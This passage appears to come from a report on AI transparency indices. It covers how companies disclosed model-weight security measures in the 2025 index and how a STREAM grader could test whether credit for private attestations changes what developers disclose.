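The closest case is an indicator in the 2025 Transparency Index on how companies protect their model weights from theft. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the US government to secure their weights found that 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures, and Wan and colleagues say the index led some of them to do so. The two groups of companies differ, so the rise from five out of 16 to eight out of 13 doesn't measure the effect of grading.

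Wan and colleagues also think that companies can meet this indicator with "minimal, if any, loss to security". Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both disclosed enough to earn the point. This suggests that graders can get companies to publish more about a sensitive subject if they ask for the right level of detail. We can't tell from this result what companies would do if graders asked for details that were dangerous to publish, because this indicator was designed to avoid requiring them.

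There is even less evidence about credit for private disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2024 that assessing what companies tell governments and customers could encourage companies to share more, but the 2025 index still counted only public information. A STREAM grader could test this idea by recording how developers disclose each item before and after the grader announces credit for attestations. If the credit works, developers should start showing reviewers hazardous details they previously withheld. If they also stop publishing harmless details, such as sample sizes and confidence intervals, and show them only to reviewers, the credit is too generous.
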